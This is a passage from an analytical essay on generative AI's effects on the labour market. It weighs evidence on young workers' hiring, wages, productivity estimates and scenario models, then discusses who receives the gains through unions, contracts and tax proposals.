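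Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment in highly exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. The gap had been 15 percent a year earlier. The 19 percent figure combines a fall of about 11 percent in the highly exposed occupations with growth of about 10 percent in the others (0.89 divided by 1.10 is about 0.81). Employment fell mainly because employers hired fewer young people, and the fall was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks instead of to assist with them.

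Fortune (2026) reported that Google economists pointed to interest rates rather than AI, while other critics suspected that technology firms had hired too many people during the pandemic. The gap persists when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms and account for exposure to interest rates and remote work, and it kept widening after interest rates peaked. But it shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present the pattern as suggestive and don't claim to have shown that AI caused it. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found weaker hiring of exposed young workers in both the United States and Britain.

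A slowdown in hiring may not raise unemployment. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even after they counted people who wanted a job but were not officially unemployed. Both findings can be right if young people who would have become programmers or customer service agents are taking other jobs. In that case total employment does not fall, as optimists expect, but some graduates may have taken worse jobs. Neither study shows how good those other jobs are.

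In a November 2026 report, the Burning Glass Institute, a labor research organization, and RAISE US estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace (reported in Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar jobs have fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million. The researchers say that employers never hired the missing workers.

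The 1.5 million figure depends on how far the old trend would have continued without AI, and the researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes. The evidence on entry-level jobs is more specific to AI. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but barely changed in the wider economy.

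Merchant's method will mostly leave out these missing hires, because a translator whose rate has fallen can write to him about it, but a graduate can't describe a job that an agency never advertised. The same limit applies to a 2026 YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers, described in SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). About 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 6 percent said they had got one that did not exist before AI. The second figure is encouraging, but nothing suggests that the people who gained jobs were the ones who had lost them.

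A general fall in pay is less certain than the fall in young people's hiring, because studies of two broad data sets produced different results. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little change in base pay, which counts against Merchant's claim that AI mainly lowers earnings. But base pay excludes bonuses, and a payroll study is likely to miss freelancers who have lost commissions. Edlich and Slok (2026) came closer to Merchant's view in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo. They found no effect on employment in occupations that use AI heavily, but a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth after 2023, concentrated among low earners. They estimated the loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each.

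### Economists' forecasts and longer tasks

Economists disagree about whether AI will reduce the number of jobs, but some of the disagreement comes from the question itself. In *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor*, Chandar reports that when the *Wall Street Journal* asked a panel of 16, five expected a net loss of jobs, eight no change and two growth. All 16 agreed that AI would raise productivity. The five who expected a net loss included Acemoglu, his co-author Restrepo and Chandar himself, who co-wrote the Stanford study.

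The question gave no clear date, so Chandar looked about 50 years ahead. He predicted that a smaller share of adults would choose to work, not that people would be unable to find work. Higher wages make an extra hour of work more rewarding, but people with large incomes from investments or government payments can afford to work less, and he expects the second effect to be stronger. A panelist could therefore vote pessimistically and still be optimistic about living standards. Chandar adds that the years before then could be painful if workers struggle to move between jobs.

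Brynjolfsson is more definite about the near future. In a *Washington Post* interview quoted in Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026), he predicted that AI would be much more capable by 2030 and that the unemployment rate would be within its historical range. But he called the effects on entry-level jobs real and widening, and warned that firms that stop hiring beginners will later lack experienced staff. His view on mass unemployment is close to Merchant's, but he worries most about people at the start of their careers.

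*How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) describes scenarios Anthropic has published for three levels of disruption, with losses of up to a fifth of white-collar jobs in four years. A fifth of the 31.9 million jobs that Burning Glass counts as white-collar would be about 6.4 million, roughly nine times the fall since April 2023.

Past data can't rule that out, because AI has become much more capable. AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step jobs with little supervision, now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Merchant expects limited replacement mainly because people must check AI's work, but this argument weakens as AI takes on longer tasks. Suppose an engineer needs two hours to check a day's worth of an agent's code. One engineer can then oversee four such tasks a day, so the firm would need to want four times as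 much software to keep all its engineers busy.

New jobs might make up for those lost. a16z reported in May that software jobs had been growing since the start of 2025, and demand for code could expand as it gets cheaper. Brynjolfsson also expects strong demand for senior coders. He and his colleagues found employment had fallen among young workers in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, but had risen among experienced workers in occupations that rely on knowledge gained through practice. But an agent that can finish a day's project is already making some of the decisions that firms used to leave to experienced people.

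Merchant's other reason for caution is cost. He told Bateman that investors' money makes it hard to tell whether AI is cheap enough to replace labor on a large scale, and that in ten years it could be either central to office work or peripheral. He expects limited replacement, which fits the payroll data up to June 2026. But those data reflect what employers had adopted by then, and they are weak evidence of how many people firms will need once they reorganize around agents that can work alone for a day.

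## Who receives the gains and who decides

If AI lets firms produce more with fewer people, someone receives the gains. Bessen told Merchant in 2019 that automation makes the pie bigger and that the issue is who gets the pieces. Merchant wrote in the same Gizmodo article that most of the gains bypass workers and go to executives. The Dutch study couldn't show that, because it tracked workers' earnings and not where the gains went. The size of the gains also matters, and economists' estimates for AI range from about 1 percent of GDP to more than 30 percent.

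### How large the gains might be

Acemoglu made the best-known low estimate in a 2024 paper, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. He worked through the calculation in round numbers when Partridge interviewed him for MoneyWeek in *No need to run from the robots*. About 20 percent of the economy consists of cognitive tasks in stable settings, such as offices, that AI could take over or assist with. He expects AI to heavily affect only a quarter of those tasks, or 5 percent of the economy, within ten years because of the cost. If it cuts costs there by 15 percent, total factor productivity (output relative to all inputs together) rises by 15 percent of 5 percent, or 0.75 percent, over the decade.

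The paper's own figures are about 0.5 to 0.7 percent. The lower figures assume smaller savings on hard tasks, where success depends on context and is difficult to measure. GDP rises more, by 1 to 1.5 percent, because firms also invest in new equipment.

The method is reasonable for small changes, but the result depends heavily on the inputs. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reran it with 19.9 percent of tasks, a productivity boost of 175 percent and a labor share of costs of 57 percent, which multiply to a gain of about 20 percent. That is too high because it treats a productivity boost as a cost saving. Someone who does 2.75 times as much work per hour costs 64 percent less per piece of work. Corrected for this, the gain is about 7 percent, still ten times Acemoglu's. It drops to 1.8 percent if firms use AI for only a quarter of the tasks, as he assumed.

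Acemoglu has mostly stood by his estimate. In June 2026 he still expected a gain of about 0.55 percent, and said that huge gains would require something close to artificial general intelligence (Lichtenberg, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, 2026). A month later he told the economist Tyler Cowen that the models had improved faster than he expected, but that the applications that would spread them to ordinary firms had been slow to arrive. He would revise his numbers up "a little bit, but not radically" (Conversations with Tyler, *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite (Ep. 286)*, 2026).

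His 5 percent is probably the most dated input, since he chose it before agents could finish a day's programming alone. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, work out what happens if AI can do more. They wrote the paper for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, and attach no probabilities to their three scenarios. In the modest one, AI affects 4 percent of tasks by 2030 and GDP is 1.6 percent higher than without AI. That is close to Acemoglu's figure, but reached in about four years instead of ten. If AI affects 12 percent of tasks, with larger savings on each, GDP is 8 percent higher. If it affects 30 percent and more than doubles productivity on those tasks, GDP is 32 percent higher.

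National statistics don't yet show anything like the larger figures. In a Federal Reserve staff review, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that AI's effect on overall productivity growth appeared small so far. American productivity growth has picked up, but they attribute this mostly to factors that predate generative AI. Most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. They still think large and lasting effects are likely. They did most of their analysis in June, before the latest models came out.

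### Why faster coding yields less software

A big gain on one task can shrink before it reaches a customer. Demirer, Musolff and Yang followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub for *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026). Coding activity, measured by the changes developers saved, rose by 40 percent with autocomplete tools, 140 percent with interactive agents and 180 percent with autonomous ones. But developers started only 50 percent more projects and put out 30 percent more releases, according to MIT Sloan.

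Demirer and colleagues blame human bottlenecks, which could produce such a gap. Suppose a release takes 100 hours, with 36 spent on coding and 64 on work that AI doesn't speed up, such as reviewing and deciding what to build. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast, the release takes 77 hours, so a team could produce 30 percent more releases in the same time. The gap would narrow if agents took over the other 64 hours too.

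They also found moderately more new apps in four app marketplaces but no increase in total use. Perhaps the new apps mostly compete for the same users' time, in which case one developer can gain from AI at another's expense. But usage figures would miss improvements in quality.

Merchant also has doubts about whether AI pays. He told Bateman that firms must count the cost of checking code and of any security holes it opens. He also said that generative AI is getting people used to software that is wrong perhaps 10 percent of the time, and he asked whether even 96 percent accuracy would be acceptable for most tasks. That question matters for long jobs, because a job with ten steps, each right 96 percent of the time, comes out right only about two times in three if nobody catches the mistakes. But agents can test and correct their own work, which weakens the objection. Merchant leaves these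 questions open and gives no estimate.

Merchant's argument about distribution doesn't depend on large productivity gains, because workers can lose even when the gains are small. If AI adds 1.5 percent to GDP while labor's share of income falls from 60 to 59 percent, workers as a group earn slightly less than before.

### Owners, workers and customers

Merchant's argument rests on three premises, though he doesn't lay it out formally. The gains from automation can go to owners, workers or consumers. Bargaining power and law affect how much each group gets. People can change both bargaining power and law by collective decision. If all three premises hold, the division of the gains is at least partly a political question.

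The scenarios by Korinek and colleagues support the premise that no group is sure to receive the gains.

| In 2030, compared with no AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labor share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Total labor income | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total capital income | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Total wages, cognitive occupations | −0.3% | −4.6% | −31.0% |
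| Average wage, other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment rate (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, the economy is a third larger and workers receive 45 percent of it, so as a group they earn almost exactly what they would have without AI. Owners of capital get nearly all of the increase. Managers, professionals, and sales and office staff lose heavily, while electricians and builders gain about as much in total.

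In *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, Tabarrok (2026) takes this as proof that a falling labor share need not mean falling labor income. He is right, and Acemoglu also told Cowen that automation lowers the labor share but not necessarily wages. The share is hard to measure. It fell to a record low of 53 percent in the United States in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), but Cowen argued that it has only fallen from 62 to 60 percent once you count pay in company stock.

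In this model, competition rather than bargaining sets wages, and the split between workers and owners depends on how quickly the economy can add capital such as data centers. In standard models, people keep building machines until the return on them falls back to normal, and in the long run all the gains go to wages. Until then, owners profit because machines are scarce, not because workers are weak. The same people might therefore lose in these scenarios as in Merchant's account, but for a different reason.

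The wage forecasts also depend heavily on the supply of capital. The State of AI reports that when Korinek and colleagues halve the responsiveness of that supply, the average wage in the extreme scenario goes from 9.7 percent above the no-AI path to 9.2 percent below it. In another variant, AI is less powerful but firms still use it mainly to replace people, and capital is scarce. GDP then rises by only 7.2 percent, and compensating the cognitive workers would take 84 percent of the gain.

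Consumers hardly appear in these figures, partly because GDP mostly leaves out what people do with AI at home. Cowen expects the gains to go to users, as they did with electricity and antibiotics, because cheap open models keep the market competitive. Acemoglu saw a roughly 30 percent chance that the big model developers fail to capture the profits, and said some users could gain in that case.

Bateman argued the consumers' side to Merchant, using the example of interpreters. They are skilled but expensive, hard to schedule and quick to tire, so a client often needs two. Everyone who can't afford that would very much welcome a device that translated speech well. Merchant answered that good interpreters keep the context that software loses and that there would have to be some mixture of the two. He admitted, "I don't have the answer there," about how to benefit customers without harming workers.

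He then argued that low prices may not last. Uber spent investors' money for years to squeeze out competitors, he said, then raised its prices, and AI companies have even more money to spend. AI companies could do the same, but it would be harder while customers can switch to an open model. Bateman also noted that many consumers prefer Uber to taxis.

Bateman's expensive grocery cooperative poses the same problem, since shoppers partly fund its staff's good pay through higher prices. Merchant replied that such trade-offs are "ultimately going to be up to us". That leaves open what we should choose, and shoppers and cashiers may well want different things.

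### Whether bargaining power explains pay

Economists who doubt that technology caused wages to stagnate strongly support the premise that power affects how the gains are split. The Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning American think tank, argues that a worker who quits may have to search for months, rearrange child care and switch health insurance, so an employer can pay somewhat less than the worker is worth without losing them. Wages can therefore vary within a range without changing the number of jobs, and bargaining power determines where in that range they fall.

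In a fully competitive market there is no such range, and pushing wages above the market level reduces employment. This happens in the model by Korinek and colleagues, where more office workers become unemployed if their pay falls more slowly. A union that protected their pay would harm some of its members in that model, but might eliminate few or no jobs in the institute's model. Which model is closer to the truth probably varies by trade. It is hard for a nurse in a town with one hospital to change employers, but freelance translators and their clients can easily find others to work with.

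The institute's best historical evidence comes from the late 1990s, when the internet spread, productivity growth rose sharply, and most workers' wages grew well because unemployment was very low. The institute blames slow wage growth since 1979 on weaker unions, a neglected minimum wage and long periods of high unemployment, and calls technology an "alibi" for those policies.

Merchant would agree with most of this. The institute also accepts his point that employers use new technology to claim more of a firm's output. But it considers the imbalance of power the root cause, and worries that debates about AI distract from it. In the mid-2010s, for example, some hiring software automatically rejected applicants who had been out of work for six months. The institute argues that banning this practice would only have changed which unemployed people were hired, because there were too few jobs.

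This contradicts Acemoglu and Restrepo's finding that automation explains most of the growth in wage inequality. The institute says that such disputes depend "almost entirely" on how competitive a labor market economists assume, so we should be cautious about its own account too.

Dean Baker, another economist on the left, notes in *On the Money* (2026) that American productivity grew by about 3 percent a year from 1947 to 1973 and that most people's wages rose quickly. About a third of private-sector workers belonged to unions in the 1950s and 1960s, compared with 6 percent now. He blames the decline in membership on law rather than technology, since Canada's unions did not shrink in the same way despite its similar economy.

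The Canadian comparison is good evidence that law affects union membership, but Baker doesn't show that Canadian pay kept up with productivity. He also considers the Taft-Hartley Act, which restricted union contracts, probably the most harmful law, yet Congress passed it in 1947, just as his period of shared prosperity began. Its effects may have built up slowly, but something else must have kept wages rising in the meantime.

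Acemoglu gave Cowen an example in which similar technology had different results for workers. When Japanese, South Korean and, to some extent, German carmakers brought in robots, they redesigned jobs and created new tasks that American companies did not. This supports Merchant's view that the machine alone doesn't determine what happens to workers. It doesn't show that bargaining power made the difference, since the foreign managers may have had a better plan.

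### Changing the rules when rivals don't

Governments have changed the rules before by legalizing unions, banning child labor and limiting working hours. But when Bateman asked for cases of society handling a new technology well, Merchant said that "industrial history kind of goes one way" and offered little beyond the postwar car plants. His examples are better evidence that workers can win a share of the gains than that they can control how employers use machines.

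Bateman's objection about foreign competition bears on this premise, because a decision to restrain AI may achieve little if other countries go ahead. Merchant replied that the Luddites' Britain faced no rival racing to build power looms first, and that he isn't very worried about Chinese AI. The point about Britain weakens his case, since it means workers today face a constraint the Luddites did not.

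The objection is much stronger against some rules than others. Clients could get around a rule requiring human translators by sending their documents abroad, but patients' bedside care has to be given where they are. A rule that divides the proceeds of automation may also slow a firm less than one that forbids it to automate. Baker adds that many European countries had faster productivity growth than the United States after the war while sharing the gains widely. Worker protection evidently didn't hold them back, although companies then couldn't move production and money across borders as easily as now.

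### Contracts, control and taxes

Merchant's immediate remedy is more union members and more contracts that cover AI. His model is the Politico journalists' contract, with its rules on notice and bargaining. He concedes that enforcing it has not been ideal, but says it at least gives workers a mechanism. Only 6 percent of private-sector workers are in unions, so very few Americans have such a mechanism. Baker would require arbitration when a new union can't get a first contract, because companies often stall until the union gives up. The Economic Policy Institute also supports AI clauses in contracts, but it wants national policy to strengthen unions generally rather than manage how firms use AI.

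Merchant would go further and give workers a say in whether and how a firm deploys a machine. He imagines the Luddites bringing machinery into their workshops under their own control, and recommends a speculative history by Miriam Cherry in which the Luddites win and cooperatives spread. He accepts that "maybe we don't get the same level of mass production" this way. That would be a real loss, since cheap cloth mattered most to people with little money.

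He also revives an idea from the period, a tax on the extra cloth that a machine made compared with a skilled worker, with part of the money going to support workers. If a weaver made 10 yards a day and a machine made 30, the owner would pay tax on 20 yards. Such a tax raises the most money from the most productive machines, where there is most to share. But an owner who used a machine to replace a skilled worker with a cheaper one, without making more cloth, would pay nothing, so the tax would miss some of the deskilling that Merchant most dislikes.

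A modern equivalent would tax the income from capital. Korinek and colleagues calculate that restoring cognitive workers' income in the extreme scenario would take about 9 percent of GDP, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined. By their figures, that is a little over a third of the extra income going to capital, so the money would exist. But they note that no government has ever made transfers of that size in response to technological change.

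Tabarrok thinks they are too gloomy. Young people can train as nurses instead of accountants, so some of the adjustment happens without anyone retraining. He also points to American unemployment benefits, which reached about 2.5 percent of GDP in 2020, and to Britain's payment of roughly 5 percent of GDP to slaveowners after abolition. Both were temporary and well below 9 percent, but neither government had an AI boom to help fund them.

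Tabarrok's other proposal is to shift taxes from wages to consumption. If workers account for 45 percent of consumption, each dollar of tax shifted saves them a dollar in wage tax and adds 45 cents in consumption tax, leaving them 55 cents better off. That assumes workers' share of consumption matches their share of income, which he expects only in the long run. Over a few years, owners would probably save much of their new income, so workers would pay a larger share of the consumption tax than he calculates.

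Baker suggests a shorter working week, since 150 million jobs at 40 hours a week provide as many hours of work as 300 million at 20. But halving the week would double the number of jobs only if the total hours of work stayed the same, and people working 20 hours would need twice the hourly pay to earn as much as before. A shorter week makes more sense as a way for workers to take some of the gains from a productivity boom as free time than as a way to create jobs.

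Taxing capital could push wages down, a risk Merchant doesn't discuss. In the extreme scenario, average wages hold up only because investors build so many new machines, and a tax could discourage them from doing so. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, consider who owns capital as well as how it is taxed. If more workers owned shares in the firms that automate, they would receive part of the profits directly, but someone would first have to buy those shares for them or give up their own.
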